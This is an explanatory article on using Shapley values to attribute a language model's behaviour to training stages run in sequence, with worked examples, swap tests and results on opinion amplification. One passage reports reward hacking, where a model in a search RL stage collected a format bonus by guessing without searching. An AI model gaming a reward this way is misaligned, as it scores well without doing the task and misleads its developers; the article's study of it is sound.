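# Shapley attribution for training stages that run in sequence

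## How language models are trained in stages, and what a Shapley value is

A large language model gets its behaviour from several stages of training, run one after another on different data and with different goals. Stage attribution means estimating how much each stage contributed to something the finished model does, such as refusing a dangerous request or making up a citation. One candidate method is the Shapley value, a rule that the mathematician Lloyd Shapley set out in 1953 for dividing a jointly earned sum among the people who earned it. The rule assumes that a group's worth doesn't depend on the order in which its members joined. But each training stage starts from the model that the previous stage produced, so applying the rule to training stages takes some care.

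### The training stages

A language model takes a stretch of text and returns a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of a word). To produce an answer, a program draws one token, appends it to the text and runs the model again. The probability of a whole answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ is therefore a product over its tokens:

$$P_\theta(y \mid x) = P_\theta(y_1 \mid x) \cdot P_\theta(y_2 \mid x, y_1) \cdots P_\theta(y_T \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{T-1})$$

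Here $\theta$ stands for the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, and $y_1$ to $y_T$ are the answer's tokens in order. Each factor depends on the prompt and the tokens already written. *Large Language Model Post-Training* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) starts its survey of training methods from this formula because every method it covers changes the same probabilities. The methods differ in the data they use and in what they push the probabilities towards.

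**Pretraining** comes first. The model is trained on a very large body of general text to assign a higher probability to the token that comes next. Nobody marks any of the text as good or bad. The resulting base model has learned a great deal about language and the world, but it is as likely to continue a question with more questions as to answer it. All later stages make up post-training.

**Supervised fine-tuning (SFT)** trains the model on example answers written by people or other models. The model still learns to predict the next token, but usually only the answer's tokens count toward the loss, so it learns to imitate the answers and not the questions. The next stage starts with a model that replies to requests in a consistent format.

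**Preference optimization** trains the model on pairs of answers to the same prompt, with one answer in each pair labelled as preferred. The most common method, direct preference optimization (DPO), makes the preferred answer more probable relative to the rejected one. It measures the change in each answer's probability against a frozen model, usually a copy of the model the stage started from, which keeps the new model from drifting too far. The next stage starts with a model that is more likely to give the kind of answer the labellers preferred.

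**Reinforcement learning (RL)** needs prompts and a way to score answers, but no example answers. In the versions now common for language models, the model writes several answers to one prompt, a program scores each, and the update makes answers that scored above the group's average more likely. When the score comes from a program that checks correctness, such as a set of tests for code, the method is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) instead uses scores from a reward model, a second network trained to predict which answers people prefer.

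Zhao and colleagues' main distinction is between learning from supplied text and learning from the model's own output. SFT and the usual form of preference optimization train on text collected beforehand, while RL trains on text the current model writes. This complicates attribution because changing the starting model for an RL stage also changes its training data, even if the prompts stay the same.

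A stage is a block of training that has its own data and objective and starts from the model the previous stage produced. A pipeline is a set of stages run in a stated order. According to Zhao and colleagues, the field has moved from fairly simple instruction-tuning recipes to pipelines that combine many stages.

### An eight-stage pipeline from 2026

Developers seldom publish a training pipeline in enough detail for outsiders to study the order of its stages. *Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), from Amazon, is an exception. It documents the post-training of a public base model with 106 billion parameters in eight stages, each starting from the checkpoint (the saved weights) that the previous stage produced.

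| Stage, in the order run | Training material | Source of the training signal |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 9.01 million examples from 17 public datasets | Imitation of the assistant's turns |
| Reasoning RL | 121,161 mathematics, science and puzzle prompts | Automatic checkers |
| Coding RL | 29,405 programming problems | Execution of tests |
| Instruction-following RL | About 14,000 single prompts and 13,000 conversations | Rubrics, some checked by code and some by a language model |
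| General agent | About 2,000 tool-use tasks | A code check on the final state of the environment |
| Coding agent | About 4,000 terminal and software tasks | Each task's own tests |
| Search agent | About 2,200 research questions | A language model comparing the answer with a known one |
| RLHF | 75,815 prompts | A learned reward model |

The list has no DPO stage. Chang and colleagues chose RL against a reward model so that the preference signal would act on the model's own answers rather than on a fixed set of pairs.

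Later stages depend on earlier ones. SFT sets the answer format that the later checkers parse, and it gives the model enough early successes for a right-or-wrong reward to reinforce. The reasoning stage starts from the weights of the model the previous stage produced. Its training prompts are chosen by testing that model and dropping the prompts it already solves more than 80% of the time and those it never solves.

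The stages run from basic to advanced capabilities, so that each can build on the one before. They also run, roughly, from rewards that are hard to game to rewards that are easy to game. Gaming a reward, or reward hacking, means scoring well without doing what the designers wanted. For example, an early version of the search stage's reward included a bonus for putting an answer in the required box, and the model learned to collect the bonus by guessing without searching. Learned reward models are especially easy to game, so RLHF, which uses one, runs last to shorten the time that training spends optimizing a weak reward.

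The stages are only roughly ordered from hard rewards to soft ones. Instruction following relies partly on a language-model judge, yet it runs before two agent stages whose rewards come from code. Chang and colleagues justify this by arguing that following instructions is close to what the model already does, which leaves little room to exploit the judge, and they saw no serious reward hacking in that stage. They also report that the instruction-following stage gains more when it starts from the reasoning checkpoint than from the SFT checkpoint, which is a small piece of evidence that a stage's position affects what it achieves.

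Earlier experiments and the compute budget shaped the sequence of training stages. Chang and colleagues say the sequence worked, but that they had not shown it to be optimal. They also warn that the order does not protect earlier gains, since every later stage updates the same weights.

### Why anyone wants stage attribution

Chang and colleagues measured each stage by a checkpoint difference: the score after the stage minus the score before it. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues, the model solved 65.6% before the coding-agent stage and 67.8% after it. The finished model was back at 65.6%. Two more stages had run in between, and because nobody had tested the model between them, the team could not say which of the two had moved the score. (The loss is eleven issues out of 500, so some of it may be noise.)

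An extra test would have located the drop, but a developer is more likely to ask what the finished model would look like if one of the stages had been left out, and the test would not have answered that. A stage can leave a score unchanged when it runs and still be the reason a later stage succeeds.

Zhang, Du and colleagues (2025) base their whole analysis in *Who Gets Credit or Blame?* on this counterfactual. They compare the final model with the one that the same training would produce if it skipped one stage's updates and carried out all the others. They define the difference in behaviour as that stage's effect, which makes it a leave-one-stage-out effect. Their motivating cases include a racial bias that might have entered in pretraining or fine-tuning, and a spurious correlation that some stage taught the model to rely on. In experiments on image classification and toxic text detection,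 they used their estimates to identify the stages associated with such correlations and to guide a follow-up repair.

How a developer can fix a harmful behavior depends on which training stage caused it. If it came from the SFT examples, the developer can replace some of them and rerun training from that stage. If it came from pretraining, the developer has to choose between an enormously expensive rerun and a later stage that masks the behavior. An auditor may also want to know the source to determine who is responsible, since separate teams or companies may have run the stages.

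Data attribution, which has a larger and older literature, traces behaviour to individual training examples. Zhang and colleagues argue that most of this work doesn't fit the problem. Its methods tend to describe the average model that a dataset would produce, whereas an auditor has to explain one particular model, and many of them assume that the order of the data doesn't matter. A stage also includes the learning rate and other optimizer settings, which change how much the same examples affect the model.

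### The Shapley value

The Shapley value comes from cooperative game theory, the study of what groups can achieve together and how to share it out. *Cooperative Games* (Serrano, 2007) gives the standard set-up, which has a finite set $N$ of $n$ players. Any group of players is a coalition, and a function $v$ assigns each coalition $S$ a number $v(S)$, its worth. The empty coalition has worth zero by convention. Since the worth depends only on which players are present, such a game can be called a set game. When player $i$ joins $S$, its marginal contribution is $v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)$.

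A player's marginal contribution usually differs from one coalition to the next, and the Shapley value is a weighted average of all of them:

$$\varphi_i(v) = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-1-|S|)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

If the $n$ players enter a room one at a time, with all $n!$ orders equally likely, the weight for $S$ is the probability that player $i$ enters to find exactly the members of $S$ there. Those members can arrive in $|S|!$ orders, and the players after $i$ can arrive in $(n-1-|S|)!$ orders, so the probability is $|S|!\,(n-1-|S|)!/n!$. The Shapley value is therefore the average, over all joining orders, of what player $i$ adds on arrival.

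*The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics* (Shapley, 1967) uses a market for gloves as an example. A version with three traders is small enough to work through by hand. Trader A has a left glove, and B and C each have a right glove. A matched pair sells for $1 and an odd glove is worthless, so a coalition is worth 1 if it contains A and at least one of the others, and 0 otherwise.

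| Joining order | A adds | B adds | C adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| A, C, B | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| B, A, C | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| B, C, A | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| C, A, B | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| C, B, A | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| **Average** | **2/3** | **1/6** | **1/6** |

A simpler method is to remove one trader from the full group and see how much less the others earn. Removing A loses the whole dollar, but removing only B or only C loses nothing, because the other two still make a pair. This method gives B and C no credit, although A could not have earned anything without one of them. The Shapley value gives each of them a share because it also counts what they add to smaller coalitions, such as A alone, where there is no other right glove. Two training stages that teach a model the same thing could be in the same position as B and C.

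A player's Shapley value has no fixed relation to its size. Serrano describes a parliament of 100 seats, with 51 needed to pass a law, in which two parties hold 46 seats each, one holds 5 and three hold one each. The party with 5 seats gets the same Shapley value as the parties with 46, because any two of the three largest parties can form a majority. The one-seat parties never turn a losing coalition into a winning one, so their value is zero.

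Shapley arrived at the formula by listing conditions that a fair division ought to meet. There are four:

- **Efficiency:** the players' values add up to the worth of the full group, $v(N)$.
- **Symmetry:** two players who add the same amount to every coalition get the same value.
- **Null player:** a player who adds nothing to any coalition gets zero.
- **Additivity:** a player's value in the sum of two games is the sum of its values in the separate games.

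Shapley proved that exactly one rule satisfies all four conditions. This uniqueness is a large part of the method's appeal, since anyone who accepts the conditions must also accept the rule. Efficiency is especially attractive for attribution because it leaves no part of the total unexplained. Additivity is convenient when a score is an average over many test prompts, because the value computed from the average score equals the average of the values computed for each prompt. Serrano considers additivity the condition with the weakest claim to fairness, and more of a mathematical convenience. But he cites a 1985 theorem by H. Peyton Young that derives the same formula without it, from efficiency, symmetry and the requirement that a player's value depend only on that player's marginal contributions.

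Shapley's 1951 working paper contained a further axiom, dropped from later versions, that the value depends only on the function $v$. Dubey (2024) revisits this axiom in *Game Representations and Extensions of the Shapley Value* and points out that it has real content, since it makes how a coalition came by its worth irrelevant to the division. The axiom looks trivial now because game theorists have come to treat the game and the function as the same thing. The joining orders in the glove table are consistent with it, because they are used only for averaging, and A and B together are worth $1 whichever of them joined first. Conitzer (2009), in *Prediction Markets, Mechanism Design, and Cooperative Game Theory*, recommends averaging over all orders when the players have no natural order.

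Machine-learning researchers already apply the Shapley value to training data. For example, *Shapley-based Data Valuation for LLM Alignment via Sequential Preference Optimization* (2025) values nine sources of preference data. The formula stays the same when the players are training stages instead of data sources. A developer can mix the text from a coalition of data sources into a single training run. Stages run in sequence, so a developer has to decide their order and what each one starts from before measuring a coalition's worth.

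## Where the Shapley value assumes that order does not matter

The Shapley formula doesn't account for the sequence in which training stages run, because it uses a single number for the worth of each coalition, whichever order its members came in. The formula does average over every order in which the players could join, but those orders only determine how much weight each marginal contribution gets.

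Suppose a developer wants a model to refuse harmful requests and has two stages available, SFT and DPO. The developer trains every possible pipeline and measures the refusal rate. These scores are invented:

| Stages run, in order | Harmful requests refused (%) |
|---|---|
| None (base model) | 10 |
| SFT | 40 |
| DPO | 20 |
| SFT, then DPO | 80 |
| DPO, then SFT | 50 |

To use the Shapley formula, the developer needs a single worth for the set {SFT, DPO}. The table gives two values, 80 and 50, and nothing about the set favours either. Real training stages can behave similarly. Acikgoz, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *Understanding the Synergy between SFT, RLVR, and OPD in LLM Post-Training* that a stage's effect depends on the state of the model it starts from.

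### One number for each set

The assumption is easiest to find by writing the Shapley value as a sum over joining orders, as Michalak, Szczepański and colleagues (2014) do in *Implementation and Computation of a Value for Generalized Characteristic Function Games*. If $\pi$ is an order of all $n$ players, and $P_i(\pi)$ is the set of players who come before player $i$ in that order, then:

$$\varphi_i(v) = \frac{1}{n!} \sum_{\pi} \bigl[v(P_i(\pi) \cup \{i\}) - v(P_i(\pi))\bigr]$$

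With players A, B and C, A comes last in two of the six orders, BCA and CBA. Both orders contribute the same term to the sum, $v(\{A,B,C\}) - v(\{B,C\})$. The usual formula groups all such repeated terms and counts them with factorial weights.

Gathering the terms is valid only if $v(S)$ is the same for every ordering of $S$. This holds for traders with gloves. But training a model with DPO and then RLVR produces a different model than training it with RLVR and then DPO, and the two may well get different scores. Going back to the longer sum doesn't help, because $v$ still takes the unordered set $P_i(\pi)$ as its input.

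Even game theorists who treat players as actually arriving in sequence usually assume that the order does not affect a coalition's worth. *Stable Allocations, Unstable Payment Paths* (2026) examines what happens when each player receives her marginal contribution when she enters. Other work studies online cooperative games, in which players arrive one at a time. Goyal, Doshi and Nath (2025) point out in *Sequential Solution Concepts in Cooperative Games with Generalized Characteristic Functions* that worth in these games still depends on which players have joined, not on their order.

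A set of $k$ stages can run in $k!$ different orders. An ordered coalition is a set of stages together with one of those orders, and $n$ stages have this many of them, including the empty one:

$$\sum_{k=0}^{n} \frac{n!}{(n-k)!}$$

For three stages the sum is 1 + 3 + 6 + 6 = 16. The gap between sets and ordered coalitions widens quickly:

| Stages | Sets | Ordered coalitions |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | 16 |
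| 4 | 16 | 65 |
| 5 | 32 | 326 |
| 8 | 256 | 109,601 |

The last row has as many stages as Amazon's Rufus-Air pipeline. A developer can rule out many of these orders because they make no sense. For example, *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) compares pipelines made from SFT, DPO and GRPO, an RL method that scores each answer against others to the same prompt. SFT always comes first because it teaches the model to put an option number where the evaluation and the later stages need one. That leaves five pipelines, and the researchers ran all of them. Two contain the same three stages, with DPO before GRPO in one and after it in the other, so they would be the same coalition in a set game. The researchers included more than one path because a single sequence can't separate a stage's own effect from effects the model inherited from earlier stages.

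Data attribution methods often also assume that the order of training examples doesn't matter. *Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2024) explains that this is true if the loss is strongly convex, meaning roughly that it is shaped like a bowl with one lowest point, and if training continues until it reaches that point. Large language models meet neither condition, because their loss isn't convex and they often see each example only once.

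Convexity wouldn't make the order of training stages irrelevant. Suppose each stage had its own bowl-shaped loss and trained until it reached the minimum. The finished model would sit at the minimum of the last stage's loss, regardless of the earlier stages. Swapping the last two stages would therefore change the result completely unless their minima coincided. The usual argument for ignoring order applies to examples that share one loss, and training stages generally don't.

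### Three ways to restore a set game

To use the ordinary Shapley value, a developer needs a rule that gives each set of stages exactly one score. There are three obvious candidates.

**The developer can run every subset in the deployed order**, leaving out the stages that aren't in the subset. The model under study had SFT before DPO, so the worth of {SFT, DPO} is 80. Michalak and colleagues define this game formally. If $\pi$ is the chosen order and $\pi(S)$ is the order that remains after deleting every stage outside $S$, the worth of $S$ is the worth of the ordered coalition $\pi(S)$. The developer also needs a skip protocol, a stated rule for how the remaining stages run when one is missing.

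The developer can average over orders by running each set of stages in every order and taking the mean score. Michalak and colleagues call the result the average game. This game gives {SFT, DPO} a worth of 65, although no model in the example refuses 65% of requests. It also gives pipelines that nobody would deploy the same weight as the real one. In the study of value preferences, ten of the fifteen non-empty ordered coalitions don't start with SFT, so those ten models might not produce an answer that the test could read.

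**The developer can pool all the data in one run**, training on a mixture of the data from every stage in the set. This removes the sequence of stages, but it also changes the training method. Pooling is straightforward when every stage uses the same loss, as two SFT stages would. For SFT and RLVR, the developer has to combine a loss on supplied answers with a reward for answers that the model writes during training. Some developers do something close to this. *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training* (2025) describes SFT followed by RL as the dominant arrangement, but lists projects that alternate between the two or merge their objectives. Zhao and colleagues treat alternating training as a separate pattern with its own failure mode, in which the two kinds of update interfere and make training unstable.

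The choice affects the total that the Shapley value divides, as well as the cost:

| Rule | Worth of {SFT, DPO} | Gain over the base model | Models to train for three stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deployed order | 80 | 70 | 7 |
| Average over orders | 65 | 55 | 15 |
| One pooled run | Needs a new run | Needs a new run | 7 |

Only the deployed-order rule is certain to divide the gain of the model the developer actually has, so it is the natural choice for explaining a finished model. Pooling suits a developer who is deciding what to put into a single mixed run, and averaging suits someone who has no reason to prefer one order.

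There is some experimental evidence that pooling loses useful information. Diaz, Paull and Tacchetti (2024), in *Rethinking Teacher-Student Curriculum Learning through the Cooperative Mechanics of Experience*, treated blocks of training material as players. A block could be a class of images, a training environment or an opponent in a game. For the unordered game, they drew from the coalition's blocks at random throughout training. For the ordered game, they trained on one block at a time and repeated this for every order. They then used the values from each game to design training schedules. The unordered values failed to produce a reasonable schedule in most settings, while the ordered values consistently led to the best order or one close to it.

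Diaz and colleagues were looking for good schedules, not explaining a finished model. They also fixed the total amount of training, so adding a block to a coalition left less time for the others. By contrast, adding a stage to a language-model pipeline normally leaves the other stages at their full length. Their result is a reason to be suspicious of pooling, but we can't use it to estimate how wrong a pooled attribution of SFT and DPO would be.

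### The Shapley value in the deployed order

With SFT before DPO as the deployed order, the invented example has four usable scores: 10, 40, 20 and 80. Subtracting 10 from each gives the empty coalition a worth of zero, as the Shapley value requires, and leaves the differences unchanged. There are two joining orders:

| Joining order in the formula | SFT adds | DPO adds |
|---|---|---|
| SFT, DPO | 40 − 10 = 30 | 80 − 40 = 40 |
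| DPO, SFT | 80 − 20 = 60 | 20 − 10 = 10 |
| **Average** | **45** | **25** |

The Shapley value gives SFT 45 points and DPO 25, which add up to the full gain of 70. Shapley's theorem still applies because any rule that gives each set of stages one number defines a set game, so this is the only division of the 70 points that meets all four of his conditions. Checkpoint differences would give SFT 30 points and DPO 40, reversing their ranking.

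The meaning of a marginal contribution changes. In the second row of the table, SFT adds 60 points because the row compares DPO alone with SFT followed by DPO. To get the second model, the developer went back to the base model, ran SFT, and then ran DPO again on the result. The row can be misread as running SFT on the DPO model, which would add 50 − 20 = 30 points.

Those 60 points have two parts. SFT accounts for 30 by raising the base model's score from 10 to 40. The other 30 come from SFT's effect on DPO, which adds 40 points to a model that has had SFT but only 10 to one that hasn't. In a longer pipeline, adding any stage but the last often means inserting it before others, so its Shapley value includes its effect on how those later stages work.

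This may be what the developer wants to know, because an SFT stage that makes a later DPO stage four times as effective has contributed something important to the finished model. But 45 then measures the effect of including SFT at its usual place in this pipeline, which may differ from its effect at another place.

The values also contain no information about other orders. The calculation does not use the score of 50 for DPO followed by SFT, so SFT would still get 45 points and DPO 25 if that score were 5 or 95. For a deployed model trained with DPO first, the same method would use 50 as the worth of the pair and give SFT 30 points and DPO 10. Both answers are correct for their own games. A stage that gets zero because it adds nothing in the deployed order might have a large effect in another.

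Published experiments sometimes include all the scores this calculation needs. *Auto-Formulating Dynamic Programming Problems with Large Language Models* (2025) trained a model with 7 billion parameters to turn written problems into mathematical ones and solve them. The starting model answered 9.1% of the test problems correctly. SFT alone raised this to 34.1%, DPO alone to 18.9%, and SFT followed by DPO to 40.2%. The deployed-order Shapley values are about 23 points for SFT and 8 for DPO, out of a gain of 31. This agrees with the researchers' conclusion that SFT contributed most of the gain, but it applies only to pipelines in which SFT runs before DPO whenever both are used.

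### Order dependence and interaction

It is easy to confuse order dependence with interaction. Order dependence means that the same stages give a different result when they run in a different order. Interaction means that the effects of the stages don't add up: the gain from running both is larger or smaller than the sum of the gains from running each alone. For stages A and B, and a pipeline that runs A before B, the size of the interaction is:

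$$\text{score}(A, B) - \text{score}(A) - \text{score}(B) + \text{score}(\text{base})$$

Changing only the last two scores in the invented example separates the two ideas:

| Case | Base | SFT | DPO | SFT, then DPO | DPO, then SFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effects add up | 10 | 40 | 20 | 50 | 50 |
| Interaction only | 10 | 40 | 20 | 80 | 80 |
| Interaction and order dependence | 10 | 40 | 20 | 80 | 50 |

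A set game can represent the first two cases without losing anything. Handling interaction is one of the main reasons to use the Shapley value. *Game-theoretic Network Centrality* (Tarkowski, Michalak and colleagues, 2018) explains how it does this by breaking the worth of a coalition into pieces called Harsanyi dividends. Each dividend is the extra worth that a particular group produces beyond what its smaller subgroups produce, and the Shapley value divides it equally among the group's members.

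In the deployed-order game, SFT alone is worth 30 points and DPO alone is worth 10. Together they are worth 70, so the pair has a dividend of 30. Each stage receives its own points and half the dividend, which gives 30 + 15 = 45 for SFT and 10 + 15 = 25 for DPO, as before.

The same calculation for DPO followed by SFT gives an interaction of 50 − 40 − 20 + 10 = 0. A developer who tested only that order would conclude that the two stages don't interact. Interaction between stages is therefore a property of a particular order. For two stages, order dependence always comes with interaction in at least one order, because if the effects added up in both, the two final scores would be equal. But stages can interact even when their order doesn't affect the final score, as the middle row of the table shows.

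The stages in the dynamic programming study also interact measurably. If the effects of SFT and DPO had added up, the model would have solved 43.9% of the problems, but it solved 40.2%. This suggests a slight overlap between the two stages, small enough that it might not appear if the experiment were repeated. When the researchers used GRPO instead of DPO, the stages reinforced each other. GRPO alone reached 23.5%, and adding SFT's gain would give 48.5%, but SFT followed by GRPO reached 58.3%. Neither comparison is evidence about order dependence, because estimating it requires a score for the same two stages in reverse order.

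### A worth for each ordered coalition

Game theorists have a more general object that can hold all five scores. Nowak and Radzik (1994), in *The Shapley Value for n-Person Games in Generalized Characteristic Function Form*, introduced games in which the order of the players affects their worth. Where $v$ gives a number to each set of players, a generalized characteristic function $v_g$ gives one to each ordered coalition:

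$$v_g : \mathcal{T} \to \mathbb{R}, \qquad v_g(\varnothing) = 0$$

Here $\mathcal{T}$ contains every ordering of every set of players. Michalak and colleagues describe a case from the economics literature in which several universities share the cost of a visit by a foreign expert. The cost depends on the expert's route, so the list of universities isn't enough to determine it.

In the refusal example, with the base model's score subtracted, the function has these values:

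| Ordered coalition | Worth $v_g$ |
|---|---|
| Empty | 0 |
| (SFT) | 30 |
| (DPO) | 10 |
| (SFT, DPO) | 70 |
| (DPO, SFT) | 40 |

In a generalized game, a developer who adds SFT to a coalition containing DPO must specify where SFT goes, because putting it after DPO adds 30 points and putting it before adds 60. A set game does not distinguish between these two cases. Game theorists have proposed different values for generalized games, partly because they disagree about which positions should count.

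Some results about ordered games need assumptions that training may not satisfy. Goyal and colleagues, for example, assume that worth never falls when another player joins at the end of a sequence. That may be reasonable for their example of people joining an organisation, but training stages often violate it. The Amazon model's score on software issues, for instance, fell during its last two stages. The definition of $v_g$ does not require this assumption and allows a stage to have a negative effect.

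A set game is the special case in which $v_g$ has the same value for every arrangement of the same stages. If that holds for a pipeline, at least approximately, the developer can use the ordinary Shapley value and ignore the extra entries. The deployed-order scores can't show whether it holds, because they include only one arrangement of each set. To find out, the developer has to train at least some of the same stages in a different order and compare the results.

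## Testing whether the order of stages changes the model

Running the same stages in another order will almost certainly change the model a little, because swapping two training steps on different losses rarely gives the same result. The developer needs to know whether the difference is large on the behaviour in question, and whether it is larger than retraining noise, the variation between runs that differ only in their random seed.

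### Two gradient steps in either order

The gradient of a loss points in the direction where the loss rises fastest, so a training step moves the weights a short distance in the opposite direction. The Hessian, the matrix of the loss's second derivatives, describes how the gradient changes as the weights move. At the starting weights $\theta$, stages A and B have gradients $g_A$ and $g_B$ and Hessians $H_A$ and $H_B$. Both stages use the learning rate $\eta$.

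If A goes first, its step takes the weights to $\theta - \eta g_A$. The gradient of B at that new point is roughly $g_B - \eta H_B g_A$, so after both steps the weights are:

$$\theta_{AB} \approx \theta - \eta g_A - \eta g_B + \eta^2 H_B g_A$$

Swapping the labels gives the other order:

$$\theta_{BA} \approx \theta - \eta g_B - \eta g_A + \eta^2 H_A g_B$$

The terms in $\eta$ cancel when we subtract one from the other:

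$$\theta_{AB} - \theta_{BA} \approx \eta^2 \,(H_B g_A - H_A g_B)$$

The gap exists because whichever step runs first changes the gradient that the other uses. It disappears if the two stages act on parts of the model that don't interact.

Stage order can matter even at a learning rate of 0.00001 if the stages run long enough to change the model. Swapping one step of A with one step of B produces a gap proportional to $\eta^2$. If A takes $T_A$ steps and B takes $T_B$, swapping the stages swaps $T_A \times T_B$ such pairs, and the gap grows to about $(\eta T_A)(\eta T_B)(H_B g_A - H_A g_B)$.

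The formula describes the model's weights, but attribution concerns its scores, so each test of order applies only to the score it measures. Two orders of the same stages can produce models with different weights but the same refusal rate, or with different refusal rates but the same arithmetic score.

### A model with one parameter

Suppose a model has a single parameter. Stage A moves it a fraction $\alpha$ of the way towards a target $a$, and stage B moves it a fraction $\beta$ of the way towards a target $b$. With $\alpha = \beta = 0.5$, $a = 0$, $b = 1$ and a starting value of 0:

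| Order | After the first stage | After the second stage |
|---|---|---|
| A, then B | 0 | 0.5 |
| B, then A | 0.5 | 0.25 |

For any values, running A before B gives a result that is higher by:

$$\alpha\beta\,(b - a)$$

In this example, the gap is 0.5 × 0.5 × 1 = 0.25. The starting value cancels, so the gap depends only on how strongly each stage pulls and how far apart the targets are. If both stages train to completion, $\alpha$ and $\beta$ equal 1 and the gap is the full distance between the targets.

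With one parameter, stages that share a target give the same result in either order. With more parameters, the order can matter. For two bowl-shaped quadratic losses with the same minimum $c$, the gap between the two orders after one step on each loss is $\eta^2 (H_B H_A - H_A H_B)(\theta - c)$, which can be nonzero when the bowls are steep in different directions.

An early theoretical result on sequential post-training does not prove that order matters, though it can easily be read that way. In *Mitigating Forgetting in LLM Supervised Fine-Tuning and Preference Learning*, Fernando, Shen and colleagues (2024) analysed a simplified language model that trains one set of weights on top of fixed features, which makes the SFT and DPO losses convex. They proved that, for some datasets, running DPO and then SFT never reaches the best compromise between the two losses, however a developer weights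 them and however long both stages run. The model forgets the first stage while it trains on the second.

That theorem compares sequential training with joint training, not one order with the other. The one-parameter model shows the difference. Suppose each stage has the loss $\tfrac{1}{2}(\theta - \text{target})^2$ and trains to completion. A then B ends at $\theta = 1$, and B then A ends at $\theta = 0$. The average of the two losses is 0.25 at either endpoint, compared with a minimum of 0.125 at $\theta = 0.5$. A developer who scored models on average loss would therefore find no order gap, even though each model fits only the stage it trained on last.

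### Causes particular to language models

Moving an RL stage changes its training text, since the model writes that text itself. (The derivation above still applies, provided that $H$ includes the effect of the weights on what the model samples.)

An earlier stage can also narrow what the model samples, which can stop it from learning in a later RL stage. GRPO compares answers within a group, so a group of identical answers produces no training signal. If a question has two options and the model gives one of them a probability of 80%, a group of eight answers will all make the same choice about 17% of the time. At 95%, this happens about 66% of the time. A stage that makes the model more certain, even without changing which option is most likely, can therefore leave a later GRPO stage with far fewer groups that produce a training signal.

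DPO's loss includes a frozen copy of the model it starts from, called the anchor policy, so changing DPO's place in the sequence also changes its loss. Fernando and colleagues used the SFT model as the anchor when SFT came first, and a model trained on the preferred answers in the DPO data when DPO came first. This is reasonable practice, but it gives the DPO-first order a short extra round of training.

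### The swap test

The test for a pair of neighbouring stages has four steps:

1. Write down what stays fixed. Each stage should keep its own examples or prompts, number of updates, batch size and learning-rate schedule wherever it runs.
2. Train both orders from the same starting checkpoint, and run any later stages unchanged on both results.
3. Repeat each order with several random seeds, which should vary the shuffling of the data, the initial values of any new weights and the sampling during RL.
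4. Score every model on the same test, and compare the order gap with the retraining noise.

The order gap is the difference between the two average scores. If the scores have standard deviations $s_{AB}$ and $s_{BA}$ across $m$ seeds for each order, the standard error of the gap is:

$$\sqrt{\frac{s_{AB}^2 + s_{BA}^2}{m}}$$

A test with few seeds can detect only a large gap between the two orders. With three seeds per order and the same standard deviation in both, the gap has to exceed about 2.3 standard deviations before a 95% confidence interval excludes zero, compared with about 0.9 for ten seeds per order. A gap below the threshold may still be real but need more seeds to detect.

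A pipeline of $n$ stages has $n - 1$ neighbouring pairs, so testing a swap of each pair takes much less compute than training every order. But a swap that makes no difference in the full pipeline could still matter when a third stage is missing, so the test is worth repeating on at least some smaller sets of stages.

### What else changes in a swap

**Hyperparameters** are the first thing to check, because developers usually tune a stage for the place where it runs. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* used a learning rate of 0.0002 for SFT, forty times the rate it used for DPO and GRPO. That rate is sensible for a stage that runs first on a base model. At the end of the pipeline, it might overwrite much of what the earlier stages did and produce a large order gap that a lower rate wouldn't. One remedy is to run the test twice, once with the original settings and once after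 a small search for good settings, with equal effort for each order. The first result describes the recipe as written, and the second is closer to what the stages can do.

Data selection raises a similar problem when the choice of prompts depends on the model from the previous stage, as in Rufus-Air's reasoning RL. A developer who moves such a stage can keep the same prompts or the same selection rule, but not both. For attribution, keeping the prompts is usually cleaner because the stage then uses the same data in both orders.

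Output format can create an order gap unrelated to the behaviour being measured. The opinion study's test records which option number a model gives the highest probability. Before any post-training, the study's three base models picked the first option on at least 94.9% of questions, so the researchers discarded those scores as meaningless. A pipeline that delays SFT could get an equally meaningless score.

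Some orders can't be run. A model learns nothing from RLVR if it never produces an answer the checker accepts, so RLVR may have to come after SFT. Pretraining can't sensibly follow the other stages. A developer could move one block of pretraining data, such as safety examples, from late to early and keep everything else the same, but that tests the timing of the data, not the order of stages. If an alternative order can't be run, the developer has no second score to compare. They can still calculate an attribution for the deployed order, but they can't claim that the order of stages doesn't matter.

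### DPO and GRPO on opinion data

The opinion study comes close to a swap test on a value-laden behaviour. It compares two training orders, SFT then DPO then GRPO and SFT then GRPO then DPO, on three public base models (Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B-Base and OLMo-2-7B). DPO and GRPO used the same learning rate and the same number of passes over the data.

The training material came from American opinion surveys. The researchers chose questions on which two groups, such as Democrats and Republicans, had different majority answers, and wrote 25 variants of each training question. They mixed the two groups' answers in eleven proportions, with one group's share ranging from 0% to 100%. For the comparison by party, each proportion had 2,500 training examples.

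Their main score is amplification, the amount by which a model exaggerates the imbalance in its data. If 70% of the training answers are Democratic and the model sides with Democrats on 85% of the questions where it sides with either group, amplification is +15 points. The scores below are averages over eight proportions, leaving out the balanced mixture and the two extremes, on questions that the training data covered in other words:

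| Groups compared by | Base model | SFT, DPO, GRPO | SFT, GRPO, DPO | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Party | Llama | +0.2 | +17.3 | 17.1 |
| Party | Qwen | +6.1 | +17.6 | 11.5 |
| Party | OLMo | +4.0 | +8.1 | 4.1 |
| Education | Llama | +5.9 | +16.6 | 10.7 |
| Education | Qwen | +2.2 | −5.7 | −7.9 |
| Education | OLMo | +1.9 | +14.8 | 12.9 |
| Religion | Llama | +4.3 | +17.6 | 13.3 |
| Religion | Qwen | +8.4 | +14.3 | 5.9 |
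| Religion | OLMo | +6.2 | +15.4 | 9.2 |

Ending with DPO gives more amplification in eight of the nine cases, and the average difference is 8.5 points.

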